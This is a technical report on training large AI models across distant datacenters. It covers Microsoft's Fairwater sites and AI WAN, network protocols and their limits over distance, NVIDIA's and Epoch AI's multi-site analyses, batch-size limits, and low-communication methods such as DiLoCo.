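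The Wisconsin site, in Mount Pleasant, opened later. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* dates the opening of its first building to April 2026, and Microsoft (2026) announced in June that the building was complete and fully operational. Epoch AI estimates its power at 369 megawatts and expects a second building to double this in February 2027. The original plan, described in Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure*, was for three buildings on 315 acres. By May 2026, satellite images showed builders preparing the ground for an expansion to eleven buildings.

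The two sites now have about 1,005 megawatts combined, slightly less than the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle alone. If Epoch AI's projection for Wisconsin is right, they will reach about 2,900 megawatts in 2028.

Particle News' *Microsoft activates Fairwater AI superfactory linking Atlanta and Wisconsin* gives the distance between the two sites as roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres). This is close to the straight-line distance, so the fiber route is probably longer. A signal needs at least 11 milliseconds for the round trip. Microsoft chose a site so far from Wisconsin because land and power were available there.

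Power could still cause trouble for a joint run. The GPUs in Atlanta have no backup generators or batteries to take over if the grid fails. Microsoft relies on a grid connection that it expects to work 99.99% of the time, which allows for about 53 minutes of outage a year. In a synchronous run, an outage in Atlanta would also stop Wisconsin, unless the software could drop the lost site and continue, as Google's does with failed slices. Both sites are on the same eastern grid, so splitting a run between them wouldn't reduce the total power swing on that grid. Microsoft smooths the swings with all three kinds of remedy that Choukse and colleagues compare.

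### How long and how fast the AI WAN is

By late 2025, Microsoft had deployed 120,000 miles (about 193,000 kilometres) of fiber for the AI WAN. This is far more than the length of the route because network operators usually count each strand in a cable separately. It would be enough for about 170 strands between the two Fairwater sites, though the network also reaches other sites. Some of the fiber is new, and some is fiber that Microsoft bought years ago.

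Microsoft says the project increased its total fiber mileage by more than 25% in a year. In October 2025, chief executive Satya Nadella said the increase was 40% in North America alone, according to Blockchain.News' *AI WAN Drives 40% Expansion in North American Optical Fiber Network* (2025). Both percentages fit the total of more than 500,000 miles that Microsoft gave around the time of its Ignite conference that November, but not the 275,000 miles reported earlier that year in Converge Digest's *HOTI25 Microsoft maps out 100B AI networking fabric*, because adding 120,000 miles is a 40% increase only if North America already had 300,000. The lower total was probably out of date, or Microsoft had counted differently.

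Microsoft didn't give a bandwidth for the AI WAN in either of its posts on the Atlanta launch. In late 2025, it put the WAN capacity of all of Azure, its cloud business, at more than 4 petabits per second, up from more than 2 earlier that year. Nadella said the AI WAN had added capacity equal to a fifth of the company's global network. Meta's figure for the links between just two of its regions is much higher, at 16 to 48 petabits per second, but the companies may measure capacity differently. Microsoft's figures are about a year old, and it planned to connect more sites across the United States, so the AI WAN is probably larger now.

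### What the sites do together

Microsoft says the linked sites form an "AI superfactory" that can finish training jobs in weeks instead of several months. Alistair Speirs, a general manager for Azure infrastructure, said a model is trained on "a network of sites supporting that one job". Microsoft names OpenAI, its own Superintelligence Team and its Copilot assistant as users, but in its announcements it doesn't name any model trained across the Wisconsin and Atlanta sites.

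The dates also leave little time for such a run. When Microsoft presented its results for the last quarter of 2025, it told investors that it had connected the two sites, but the Wisconsin building wasn't yet fully operational. A full-scale run over both could hardly have begun before April 2026. Atlanta could have worked with one of Microsoft's older supercomputers before then, since the AI WAN also connects those.

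"One job" may also mean something looser than synchronous training. Microsoft lists reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation among the work it can distribute over the network. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and learns from their scores, so one site could produce the answers while another updates the model. The sites would then need to exchange data much less often than once per training step.

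Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, described synchronous training and said that developers need to train across multiple regions. He added that nobody had "really run into that problem yet" because nobody else had reached Microsoft's scale. Google had trained Gemini Ultra at several sites two years earlier, though perhaps all in one region. Russinovich was describing what developers need, not reporting a finished run.

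### From one chip to a distant one

Microsoft runs separate networks for traffic within a rack, within a site and between sites, as Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* explains. In a rack, NVIDIA's NVLink connects 72 GPUs. Microsoft gives its bandwidth as 1.8 terabytes per second, which probably means 900 gigabytes each way. Between racks, each GPU has an Ethernet connection of 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second. This traffic passes through two tiers of switches. The building has two storeys to shorten the cables.

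To send data to another site, optical equipment turns each stream into light of a slightly different wavelength. One strand of fiber can carry dozens of wavelengths at once, and a filter at the far end separates them. Amplifiers along the route keep the light strong enough to read. WhiteFiber (also spelled WhiteFibre), the company that sells two linked datacenters as one cluster, gets a total of 136 terabits per second from 12 strands, according to company figures reported by Lagonsin. If six strands carry the traffic in each direction, each strand carries about 23 terabits per second, which would take about 28 wavelengths at 800 gigabits per second each.

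At the far site, the data passes through the local switches to the right rack and GPU. The link between the sites has by far the least bandwidth per chip. Even if Microsoft gave Atlanta all 4 petabits per second of Azure's WAN capacity, each of 330,000 GPUs would get about 12 gigabits per second, compared with 800 inside the site.

### Hierarchical all-reduce

A developer can work with such a low-bandwidth link by first adding up gradients within each site, a method called hierarchical all-reduce. Suppose two chips in Wisconsin have gradients of 3 and 5 for one parameter, and two chips in Atlanta have gradients of −2 and 2.

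1. The chips in each site add up their gradients, which gives 8 in Wisconsin and 0 in Atlanta.
2. The sites exchange these sums, and each adds the other's to its own. Both now have the total, 8.
3. Each site passes the total on to all its chips.

Only one number crosses between the sites in each direction, however many chips each site has. With a real gradient of billions of numbers, each chip finishes one slice of its site's sum and exchanges it with the chip that has the same slice at the other site. No single chip has to collect the whole sum, and all the chips share the work of sending.

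If Meta had put 64 of Llama 3 405B's 128 copies at each of two sites, and each copy had sent its own 810-gigabyte gradient to the other site, about 52 terabytes would have crossed each way in every training step. Hierarchical all-reduce cuts this to 810 gigabytes because each site sends only the sum of its 64 gradients, which takes up the same amount of data as one gradient.

An ordinary ring all-reduce can be nearly as good or very bad, depending on the order of the ring. If the ring passes through all the copies in Wisconsin before it goes to Atlanta, it crosses between the sites only twice, and about 1.6 terabytes travel each way. With the copies in random order, the ring crosses about 64 times, and the traffic is back to 52 terabytes. Each piece of the gradient would also cross about 127 times in sequence and spend 0.7 seconds in the fiber. Topology-aware communication software avoids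 this by planning the exchange around where each chip is.

### Why datacenter protocols struggle over distance

Chips in a cluster usually communicate by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card writes data straight into another machine's memory. RoCEv2 is a common protocol for doing this over Ethernet. *ScaleAcross* (Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2026) points out that RoCEv2 doesn't naturally extend to wide areas, and that the newer Ultra Ethernet is mainly for short to medium distances. *Scale-across AI*, a case study by DriveNets, which supplied WhiteFiber's network, attributes RoCEv2's limit to latency, jitter (variation in latency) and lost packets (the small units into which networks divide data).

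Suppose a GPU sends data at 800 gigabits per second to a site 1,000 kilometres away. The signal takes 5 milliseconds each way, so no reply can arrive for 10 milliseconds. In that time the GPU sends 8 gigabits, or 1 gigabyte. In a building with a round trip of 10 microseconds, it would send 1 megabyte before a reply arrived.

To keep a gigabyte in flight, the sender has to transmit that much before receiving confirmation that any of it has arrived. If its settings allow only 1 megabyte of unconfirmed data, it will send 1 megabyte every 10 milliseconds and use a thousandth of the link. Inam and colleagues saw a similar effect in a software emulation of two datacenters with a 22-millisecond round trip, where throughput was only about 800 megabits per second, equivalent to about 2 megabytes in flight.

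Long distances also require larger switch buffers. A receiving switch that is filling up can signal the sender to pause, but the signal takes 5 milliseconds to arrive. Half a gigabyte is already in transit when the switch sends the signal, and the sender transmits another half gigabyte before the signal reaches it. The switch therefore needs a gigabyte of free memory for this one flow, far more than ordinary datacenter switches have available.

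Congestion control, which slows senders down when a route is overloaded, also reacts too late. In the Llama 3 example, hierarchical all-reduce would leave each GPU with about 100 megabytes to send to the other site. Sending this at 800 gigabits per second takes 1 millisecond, so the burst ends long before a congestion signal could reach the sender.

When a packet is lost, older RDMA hardware resends everything from that packet onwards, which here could mean resending a gigabyte to replace a few kilobytes. Newer hardware can resend only the missing packet, but the replacement still takes at least another 10 milliseconds to arrive, and in synchronous training all the chips may have to wait for it.

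Large flows can also end up on the same path. Networks usually assign each flow a path using a formula based on its addresses and port numbers. This spreads thousands of small flows fairly evenly, but training produces a few huge ones. If four flows are assigned at random to four paths, the chance that each gets its own is only about 9%. Inam and colleagues cite earlier work in which separate flows between the same two GPUs received identical port numbers, which put them all on one path.

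Finally, when a link broke, the emulated network took about 180 seconds to find another path under the default settings of a standard routing protocol, which is as long as 30 steps of a run like Llama 3's. When the routers checked each other every 10 milliseconds, recovery took about 110 milliseconds. The emulation was small and trained a model of only 82 million parameters, so these results illustrate the mechanisms but don't predict how the AI WAN would perform.

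### Remedies within and between sites

OpenAI developed MRC (Multipath Reliable Connection) with Microsoft, NVIDIA and three other chip companies to handle collisions, losses and broken links. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) explains that the sender's network card spreads the packets of one transfer over hundreds of paths. The packets can arrive out of order because each one includes the memory address where its contents belong. If a packet goes missing, the card stops using that path, resends the data and later tests whether the path works again. A switch too congested to forward a whole packet sends only the header, so that the receiver knows what to request again.

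MRC also simplifies very large clusters. OpenAI splits each GPU's 800-gigabit connection into eight 100-gigabit connections, each to a separate network. A switch with 64 fast ports can then work as one with 512 slower ports. In a two-tier network, the lower switches use half their ports for GPUs and half for the upper switches, so the maximum is 512 × 256, or about 131,000 GPUs. With 64 ports per switch, the maximum would be 64 × 32, or 2,048. During the training of a recent model, OpenAI restarted four upper switches without having to coordinate with the team running the job.

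MRC operates within a site. OpenAI describes it as a protocol for large training clusters, and the description covers the GPUs' network cards and the two tiers of switches but not links between sites. MRC's main advantage, that it can route around a failure within microseconds, would also shrink over distance because it depends on replies coming back that fast, as they do within a cluster. A reply between Wisconsin and Atlanta takes at least 11 milliseconds.

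On the long-distance links, operators mostly try to prevent congestion rather than react to it. Microsoft reserves the AI WAN for AI traffic, makes the routes as direct as possible and describes the result as congestion-free. Inam and colleagues changed how network cards assign port numbers so that large flows are less likely to share a path, which made the load on the links up to 13.7% more even. In *GeoPipe*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025) used optical equipment with large buffers and paused the sender before the buffers overflowed. When they halved the speed of a switch port to create congestion, throughput stayed stable and no packets had to be resent.

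### WhiteFiber and GeoPipe

WhiteFiber and GeoPipe give actual figures for links between sites, but those links are much shorter than Microsoft's. The last column shows how long it would take to send Llama 3 405B's gradient once if the stated bandwidth is available in each direction.

| Link | Distance | Bandwidth | Round trip | Kind of figures | Time for 810 GB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
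| WhiteFiber, two sites in Georgia | 83 km | 136 Tbit/s | 0.9 ms | Vendor's own | 0.05 seconds |
| GeoPipe, three sites | 120 km | 3.2 Tbit/s | About 1.2 ms, from the distance | Researchers' testbed | 2 seconds |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin to Atlanta | About 1,100 km | Not public | At least 11 ms, from the distance | Press report of the distance | Unknown |

WhiteFiber's latency is believable, since light needs about 0.83 milliseconds for the round trip. The company had earlier reported a test at 111.2 terabits per second over the same distance. But these figures describe only the link, and Lagonsin's report doesn't include the speed of any training run. The bandwidth also looks smaller when many GPUs share it, because just 170 GPUs with 800-gigabit-per-second connections running at full rate would use all 136 terabits per second.

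Dai and colleagues measured training on 64 Huawei Ascend chips, using Llama 2 models of up to 72 billion parameters. They kept tensor parallelism inside each server and sent only pipeline traffic between the sites. In a conventional pipeline, a chip waiting for results from a distant site soon runs out of work. Their method, GeoPipe, has chips run extra forward passes at the start to stay busy while the data travels. Each extra pass takes up memory until the matching backward pass, so memory limits how much delay the method can hide.

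GeoPipe cut the share of time spent idle by up to 78.91% compared with the conventional schedule, but the average step became only about 9.1% faster. Idle time must therefore have been a small part of each step under the conventional schedule, probably about a tenth. The testbed also had 50 gigabits per second of long-distance bandwidth for each chip, about four times what each GPU in Atlanta would get if they shared all of Azure's WAN. The result shows that pipelining can work well over 120 kilometres, but it doesn't show that pipelining would work well at Fairwater's size or distance.

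Dai and colleagues also suggest that a company could keep a model's first and last layers on its own premises and rent chips for the layers in between, so that the cloud provider never receives the training text. The provider would also perform only part of the run's computation and might not know how large the whole run was.

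## NVIDIA's 1,000-kilometre test and the limits of distance

In 2025, NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on GPUs in two datacenters about 1,000 kilometres apart. The run reached over 96% of the speed of the same number of GPUs at one site. Microsoft's two Fairwater sites are about as far apart, but Microsoft hasn't published training results for them. NVIDIA's test covers only one distance and a fairly small number of chips. A design by Epoch AI for a much larger network helps show what would happen with more chips and longer links.

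### The test between Chicago and Ashburn

NVIDIA described the test in *Turbocharge LLM Training Across Long-Haul Data Center Networks with NVIDIA NeMo Framework*, a post that also promotes the company's training software. The test compared training Nemotron-4 340B on 3,072 GPUs in an Oracle cloud datacenter in Chicago with training it on the same number of GPUs split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. The GPUs did useful calculations at 51% of their theoretical top speed with one site and 49% with two.

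The round trip between the sites took 21 milliseconds, about twice the time light needs to travel through 1,000 kilometres of fiber and back. Either the cable follows an indirect route (up to 2,100 kilometres each way) or network equipment causes part of the delay. Estimates based on map distance can therefore understate the delay.

NVIDIA used data parallelism between the sites, with a hierarchical all-reduce at every step, so only each site's summed gradient had to cross the long link. It also had the chips at each site share one full set of the running averages that guide each update, so they could collect the updated parameters from one another instead of from the other site. The software cut the gradient into chunks, so one chunk could travel between the sites while the chips were still working on the next.

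NVIDIA hasn't published the run's duration, its token count or the link's bandwidth. The test therefore shows how fast training runs over this distance, but not whether such a run would stay stable for months. Model quality is less of a concern, because adding up all the gradients at every step gives the same result as training at one site, apart from rounding.

The small number of GPUs also made the test easier. If they were H100s and the batch had 16 million tokens, as in Llama 3, each step would have taken about 22 seconds, a thousand times as long as the round trip. A link of 250 gigabits per second could have carried the 680-gigabyte gradient in that time. With 100,000 GPUs and the same batch, a step would last 0.7 seconds. The link would then need to carry about 8 terabits per second, and the round trip would take 3% as long as the step.

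### The time to synchronise

The time that sites need to combine their gradients is roughly

synchronisation time = latency + amount of data ÷ bandwidth

A training run is practical only if the chips exchange data in much less time than they spend calculating in each step, or do most of the exchange while they calculate.

How much of the gradient exchange can overlap with computation depends on how the developer divides the batch. Each copy of the model usually processes its share in several pieces, adding up the gradients as it goes. In Chen and colleagues' model of this process, the exchange for a group of layers can't start until the last piece has passed back through them. A copy that processes 16 pieces one after another can therefore overlap the exchange only with the last piece's backward pass. Some of the exchange always adds to the step time, because the layer nearest the input finishes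 last, when there is no backward computation left to overlap with.

*Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for each message but gets a far worse result than NVIDIA. It simulates training the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 8,192 GPUs at two sites. Training was about 26 times slower at 1,000 kilometres than at 300 metres with H100s, and about four times slower with the older and slower A100s. The paper concludes that sites should ideally be 10 to 100 kilometres apart.

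The difference probably comes from how the chips send data. In the simulation, they exchange gradients layer by layer, and messages in this kind of training are typically 1 to 100 megabytes. At the simulated 100 gigabytes per second, a 1-megabyte message takes 0.01 milliseconds to send but 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres. If the chips wait for each message to arrive before sending another, the link is idle 99.8% of the time and more bandwidth hardly helps. NVIDIA's software instead overlaps its transfers with other work. Papavasileiou and colleagues, who all work for the optical fiber maker Corning, argue for hollow-core fiber, in which light travels through air and takes a third less time. In their simulation, it reduced the slowdown from 26-fold to 17-fold.

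### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

Epoch AI worked out how a developer could train one model with 10 gigawatts of power spread over the eastern United States. It chose 23 gas power plants with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity each, and imagined a datacenter beside each one. The largest, in Maryland, produces only 2% of what it could in a year because it mostly runs at times of peak demand. A 4,800-kilometre ring of fiber would connect the sites. Epoch AI doesn't expect that much power to be available from these particular plants, but takes them as a sign that similar amounts are available nearby.

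The sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs, and the run would last 100 days. It would train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, only 4 trillion of which are used for any one token, on 2,000 trillion tokens. Every site holds at least one full copy of the model and processes a share of the batch in proportion to its power. The gradients travel around the ring in both directions at once, so each link carries about one gradient's worth of data each way, and the latency equals that of one trip around the ring.

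At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is 1.15 × 10^15 bits. A link of 6 petabits per second carries this in 0.19 seconds, and 4,800 kilometres of fiber add 24 milliseconds, for a total of about 0.22 seconds. Each step has 4.8 seconds of calculation, so even if none of the exchange overlapped with it, the exchange would lengthen the run by only 4.5%, or four and a half days.

The result depends heavily on bandwidth. The table shows the formula's results for slower links and for a model with 2 trillion parameters, with the step kept at 4.8 seconds.

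| Bandwidth of each link | 72 trillion parameters | Share of the step | 2 trillion parameters | Share of the step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 Pbit/s | 0.22 s | 4.5% | 0.03 s | 0.6% |
| 400 Tbit/s | 2.9 s | 60% | 0.10 s | 2% |
| 10 Tbit/s | 115 s | 2,400% | 3.2 s | 67% |

At 400 terabits per second, the 100-day run would take 160 days unless much of the exchange overlapped with calculation. At 10 terabits per second, it would take almost seven years. For the smaller model, 400 terabits per second is plenty, and even 10 might be enough if most of the exchange overlapped with calculation. Meta's links between pairs of regions are already faster than 6 petabits per second, which is 30 times the total capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA, at 200 terabits per second.

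Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, compared with $90 billion to build the datacenters and over $150 billion for the racks of GPUs. About $290 million would go to buying 120 pairs of fiber and burying them along highways, and the other $120 million to switches. The burial cost is the same however much fiber goes into the trench. The estimate doesn't list the transceivers that turn each 800-gigabit stream into light. The ring would need about 345,000 of them, which at an assumed price of $5,000 each would add $1.7 billion and bring the network's cost to about 2% of the cost of building the datacenters.

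Epoch AI expects developers to prefer single campuses for reasons other than cost. It says that using many sites requires more permits, adds points of failure and carries the risk that training methods will change. It also makes it harder to schedule the work, save the model's state and find skilled workers. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to spread out for projects above 10 gigawatts. Some campuses, including New Carlisle, have already outgrown a gigawatt. Power lines set another limit, as even the highest-capacity lines in the US carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances.

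### Batch size and the length of a step

The 4.8-second step in this design depends on an assumption about batch size. Larger batches give the chips more to calculate between exchanges, but beyond a certain size the model learns little more per step. The extra text makes the estimate of the best update direction more precise, and once that estimate is good enough, adding more text is mostly redundant.

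Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the trade-off with a formula:

tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size)

A training run needs the minimum number of tokens to reach a given quality when its batches are very small, and twice as many at the critical batch size. Doubling a small batch nearly halves the number of steps, but doubling a batch already far above the critical size mostly wastes computation.

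Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens and doesn't depend on model size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also finds that it depends mostly on the amount of text. Epoch AI extrapolated the square-root rule to 2,000 trillion tokens and got a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. At that batch size, the run would take about 1.8 million steps, and finishing it in 100 days would leave 4.8 seconds per step.

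This is a very long extrapolation. One of the larger models in the study by Bergsma and colleagues had 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens, a twenty-thousandth of what Epoch AI's run would use. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model from 2024, was trained with batches of at most 63 million tokens. If that were also the limit for Epoch AI's run, each step on the same cluster would last 0.27 seconds, and 0.22 seconds of synchronisation would almost double it. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) notes that the cost of experiments has severely limited research on the best batch size for large models, so this uncertainty won't be easy to remove.

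Training at the critical batch size also requires twice the minimum number of tokens. According to the formula, a batch a quarter as large would require only 1.25 times the minimum. Each step would last 1.2 seconds, and synchronisation would add 18% to that. The run would still reach the same quality in about 29% less time, provided the chips within each site ran as efficiently with the smaller batch. Epoch AI's design could therefore use somewhat smaller batches, but each reduction would make training time depend more on the network.

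Smaller models leave less time between exchanges. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active, and more than 30 trillion training tokens. By the square-root rule, its critical batch would be about 135 million tokens. On the full 10-gigawatt cluster, a step would take about 40 milliseconds, not much longer than the 24 milliseconds of latency. But the whole run would take only three hours, so nobody would need such a cluster for it. With 4.8-second steps, the run would take 12 days and need only about 90 megawatts, which many single sites have.

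### Which work to split between sites

Tensor parallelism fails first as distance grows. If a run like Llama 3's split it between sites, over 100 terabytes would have to move between them in every step. Even the 136-terabit-per-second link that WhiteFiber built over 83 kilometres would need about six seconds, as long as the step itself, and the chips would be idle for much of that time. NVIDIA also advises against splitting two related forms of parallelism between sites. Context parallelism divides a long text among chips, and expert parallelism puts different parts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. Both need frequent exchanges within a layer.

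That leaves pipeline and data parallelism. Chen and colleagues favour pipelines. Their program, CrossPipe, reorders a pipeline's work to suit the latency and bandwidth of each link. Conventional pipelines follow a fixed order, so a slow link can leave a chip idle even when the chip has other work it could do. CrossPipe fills these gaps with other forward or backward passes. Dai and colleagues, who built GeoPipe, also prefer pipelines between sites, because each stage sends predictable amounts of data to just one other stage.

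Chen and colleagues simulated training Llama 3 405B across two sites and found that pipeline parallelism was up to 3.05 times as fast as data parallelism when the link carried 4 gigabytes (32 gigabits) per second. At 64 gigabytes per second, pipeline parallelism was 1.3 times slower than training at one site. Beyond 1,024 gigabytes (about 8 terabits) per second, the choice between the two methods hardly mattered. Latencies from 4 to 128 milliseconds made little difference, because each pipeline stage spent about 109 milliseconds on the forward pass for each piece of text.

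Several assumptions in this comparison favour pipelines. The simulation optimises the order of work in the pipeline but doesn't let data parallelism overlap its long-distance exchange with calculation, although NVIDIA did so in its test. The slowest link is also far too slow for either method. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the exchange in data parallelism would take about 200 seconds per step, compared with roughly 10 seconds of calculation. Even a threefold improvement would leave the run several times slower than at one site.

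Their physical experiments were small. They measured the largest saving in training time, 33.6%, on 32 chips in one supercomputer, with software adding delays to imitate a second site. They assume no more than four sites, while Epoch AI's design has 23. When they went from two sites to four with the longest delays, processing each piece of text took 22.8% longer, even with extra memory and a larger batch.

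*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes much larger runs at Meta. Since the pre-training of Llama 4, Meta has run jobs on more than 100,000 GPUs across several buildings, with data parallelism between buildings and pipeline parallelism within them. About 11% of the traffic passes between buildings. To study longer distances, Li and colleagues built a testbed with spools of up to 500 kilometres of fiber.

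Whether data parallelism or pipeline parallelism was faster depended on the model and the batch size. For a 17-billion-parameter dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, data parallelism was 28% faster when the link had a sixteenth of the bandwidth that the GPUs could use. Pipeline parallelism was faster when the batch was small, because a smaller batch reduces the traffic between pipeline stages but not the size of the gradient. It was also 49% faster for a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts, because adding experts makes the gradient larger but doesn't change the size of the results passed between layers.

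Epoch AI's hypothetical model is of the second type, so a pipeline might save bandwidth. If its layers were as wide as Llama 3's, the results crossing each boundary would total about 36 terabytes each way per step, compared with 144 terabytes for the gradient. But a model of this size would probably have wider layers, which would reduce the saving. Data parallelism also works better when sites differ in size or when one is lost, because a pipeline would lose the layers held at that site.

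### Lost data and failed sites

The formula for synchronisation time leaves out packet loss. Li and colleagues saw more than 20 times as much packet loss between Meta's regions as within a building, and replacing a lost packet takes at least one round trip. They simulated a 100,000-GPU run and raised the latency of the links between buildings from 0.05 to 1 millisecond, equal to about 200 kilometres of fibre. This made each step 7% longer with data parallelism and 10% longer with pipelines. When the network also lost two packets in 10,000, the same increase in latency made steps 30% and 93% longer, respectively. The simulated network cards used an older method that resends the lost packet and everything sent after it, so newer cards should do better.

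Packet loss varies widely between networks. Khalilov, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured it in *SDR-RDMA* on a publicly funded internet provider's link between Lugano and Lausanne, which are about 350 kilometres apart. The link lost between one in 10,000 and one in 100 small packets, and more than one in ten large packets in the worst trials. The paper cites loss rates as low as one in 100 million on Microsoft's private fiber. A developer with its own fiber therefore has a big advantage over one that rents a shared connection.

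Khalilov and colleagues also modelled a link of 3,750 kilometres. At 400 gigabits per second, a message of 128 mebibytes (134 million bytes) takes under 3 milliseconds to send, but replacing one lost packet takes at least 25 milliseconds. The real delay would be longer, because light in ordinary fiber would need 37.5 milliseconds for the round trip. Their alternative is erasure coding, in which the sender adds spare data so the receiver can reconstruct missing packets without asking for them again. In their main example, a fifth of the traffic is spare data. Erasure coding was up to 6.5 times faster on average than resending, but resending worked better for very large messages on links that lose few packets.

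Ordinary internet connections have a similar problem. According to *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026), a single connection with a 56-millisecond round trip and one lost packet in 100,000 reaches only about 0.5 gigabits per second, however fast the link is. Doubling the distance would halve that speed.

Epoch AI assumes that only about one packet has to be resent per synchronisation. If the links lost one packet in 100,000 instead, nearly every stage of the exchange would have to wait for resent packets. Each wait would take only about 2 milliseconds, because neighbouring sites in the ring are about 210 kilometres apart. Over the 22 stages, this would add roughly 45 milliseconds and raise the synchronisation time from 0.22 to 0.26 seconds.

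Whole sites can fail too. If the grid supplied each of the 23 sites 99.99% of the time, as Microsoft expects in Atlanta, power outages across the sites would total about five and a half hours over the 100-day run. The other sites could continue during an outage if the software dropped the site without power.

### The limits at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 kilometres

For latency to add no more than 5% to a run's duration, each training step must last at least 20 times as long as the network round trip. On Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt cluster, this sets a minimum batch size.

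| Distance between sites | Round trip in fiber | Shortest step | Smallest batch on the 10-gigawatt cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 km | 1 ms | 0.02 s | 4.6 million tokens |
| 1,000 km | 10 ms | 0.2 s | 46 million tokens |
| 10,000 km | 100 ms | 2 s | 460 million tokens |

At 100 kilometres, the limit is bandwidth. The smallest batch is well below what developers already use, but a link like WhiteFiber's would need 8.5 seconds to send the gradient of the 72-trillion-parameter model. More fiber solves this, and it costs little over this distance compared with the datacenters.

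Bandwidth is still the main limit at 1,000 kilometres, though latency and packet loss become more limiting as distance grows. With the 21-millisecond latency that NVIDIA measured, the smallest batch would be about 96 million tokens, which is more than DeepSeek-V3 used but far less than Epoch AI's estimate for a run of this size. Packet loss can slow training badly at this distance, but private fiber and better protocols can keep it under control.

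At 10,000 kilometres, batch size limits a cluster this large. A batch of 460 million tokens is several times larger than DeepSeek-V3's, and the extrapolation is the only evidence that it would work well. A cluster a tenth as large could use a tenth of the batch, but would take ten times as long to train the same model. Bandwidth is also harder to add under an ocean. A cable like MAREA would take 5.8 seconds to send the largest gradient, but only 0.16 seconds to send the gradient of a model with 2 trillion parameters. Each lost packet would add a delay of at least 100 milliseconds.

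A developer that can afford the fibre can therefore train synchronously across several US states or European countries, but it may do better to synchronise less often between continents.

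## Training with infrequent synchronisation: Google's and Core Automation's runs

In low-communication training, sites combine their results only occasionally. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Google has since used a newer version to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. In November 2026, the company Core Automation reported training a model of about 32 billion parameters on two clusters about 9,000 miles (14,500 kilometres) apart.

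### How DiLoCo works

All the sites start with the same copy of the model and then repeat four steps.

1. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the text for a fixed number of steps, H, without contacting the others.
2. Each site calculates its net change, which is the difference between the parameters it started with and the ones it has now.
3. The sites average their net changes.
4. A second update rule, the outer optimiser, applies the average to the parameters from the start of the round, and every site continues from the result.

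Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, write this as two formulas. Here θ stands for the parameters, t for the current step and M for the number of sites:

Δ = (1/M) × sum over all sites m of [θ(t−H) − θₘ(t)]

new θ = OuterOpt(θ(t−H), Δ)

Suppose two sites start with a parameter at 10 and end the round with 8 and 9. The parameter has fallen by 2 at one site and 1 at the other, an average of 1.5. Subtracting that average from 10 would give 8.5, the average of the two sites' values. DiLoCo's outer optimiser has momentum, so it also takes earlier rounds into account. If the parameter has been falling for several rounds, the new value will be lower than 8.5. In the original DiLoCo experiments, momentum gave much better models than plain averaging.

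A net change is as large as a gradient, but the sites send it only once every H steps, so traffic falls by a factor of H. But the link still has to carry the whole model in one burst. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the parameters into fragments and sends them at different times while the chips keep training. The sites can also shorten each number from 16 bits to 4. Combined with 24 steps between exchanges, the shorter numbers reduce traffic by a factor of 96, close to the hundredfold reduction that Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* gives for Streaming DiLoCo with 4-bit numbers. In a run like Llama 3's, with six-second steps, each site would need to send about 11 gigabits per second instead of 1.1 terabits.

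The drawback of DiLoCo is that the copies of the model diverge between exchanges. Unlike synchronous training, it therefore produces a different model from the one that training at one site would produce, and only experiments can show whether that model is as good.

### How Google's sites stop waiting for one another

Earlier versions of DiLoCo still required every site to take part in every exchange, so one failed or slow site held up the others. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes this requirement. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each with a full copy of the model. A central program, the syncer, keeps the shared parameters and runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips.

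Google split the model into 24 fragments and updated each fragment every 24 steps, so one fragment was due at every step. After each step, a learner sends the syncer a count of how much text it has processed since its last update. The syncer can proceed once a minimum number of learners have reported, which Google usually set to one. It collects the fragment from those learners, combines their changes and sends out the new version, which each learner copies over its own. Each exchange is allowed two training steps, during which the learners keep calculating.

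With a minimum of one learner, the syncer might act on a single learner's work most of the time. It therefore waits for more learners in any time left before the update is due. Google tested this "grace window" on a 2-billion-parameter model, with eight learners on two generations of TPU that ran at different speeds. When the syncer waited for all eight, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. With a minimum of one and no grace window, this rose to 100%, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace window raised the score to 37.0 and kept the chips fully busy.

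The syncer also gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. If two learners use batches of the same size and one completes half as many steps, its change counts half as much.

Averaging also shrinks the update when there are many learners, because their changes point in almost unrelated directions and partly cancel out. The average of 16 changes is only about a quarter as long as a typical one. Google averages the lengths and the directions separately to keep the update at full size. In a test with 16 learners, doing this for all parameters except the embeddings (the ones that turn words into numbers) raised the average image score from 28.2 to 33.6.

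After a short interruption, a learner continues with slightly outdated parameters and receives fresh fragments one at a time. After a long interruption, it copies the state of a healthy learner and then applies the updates that arrived during the transfer. The other learners can usually keep training throughout.

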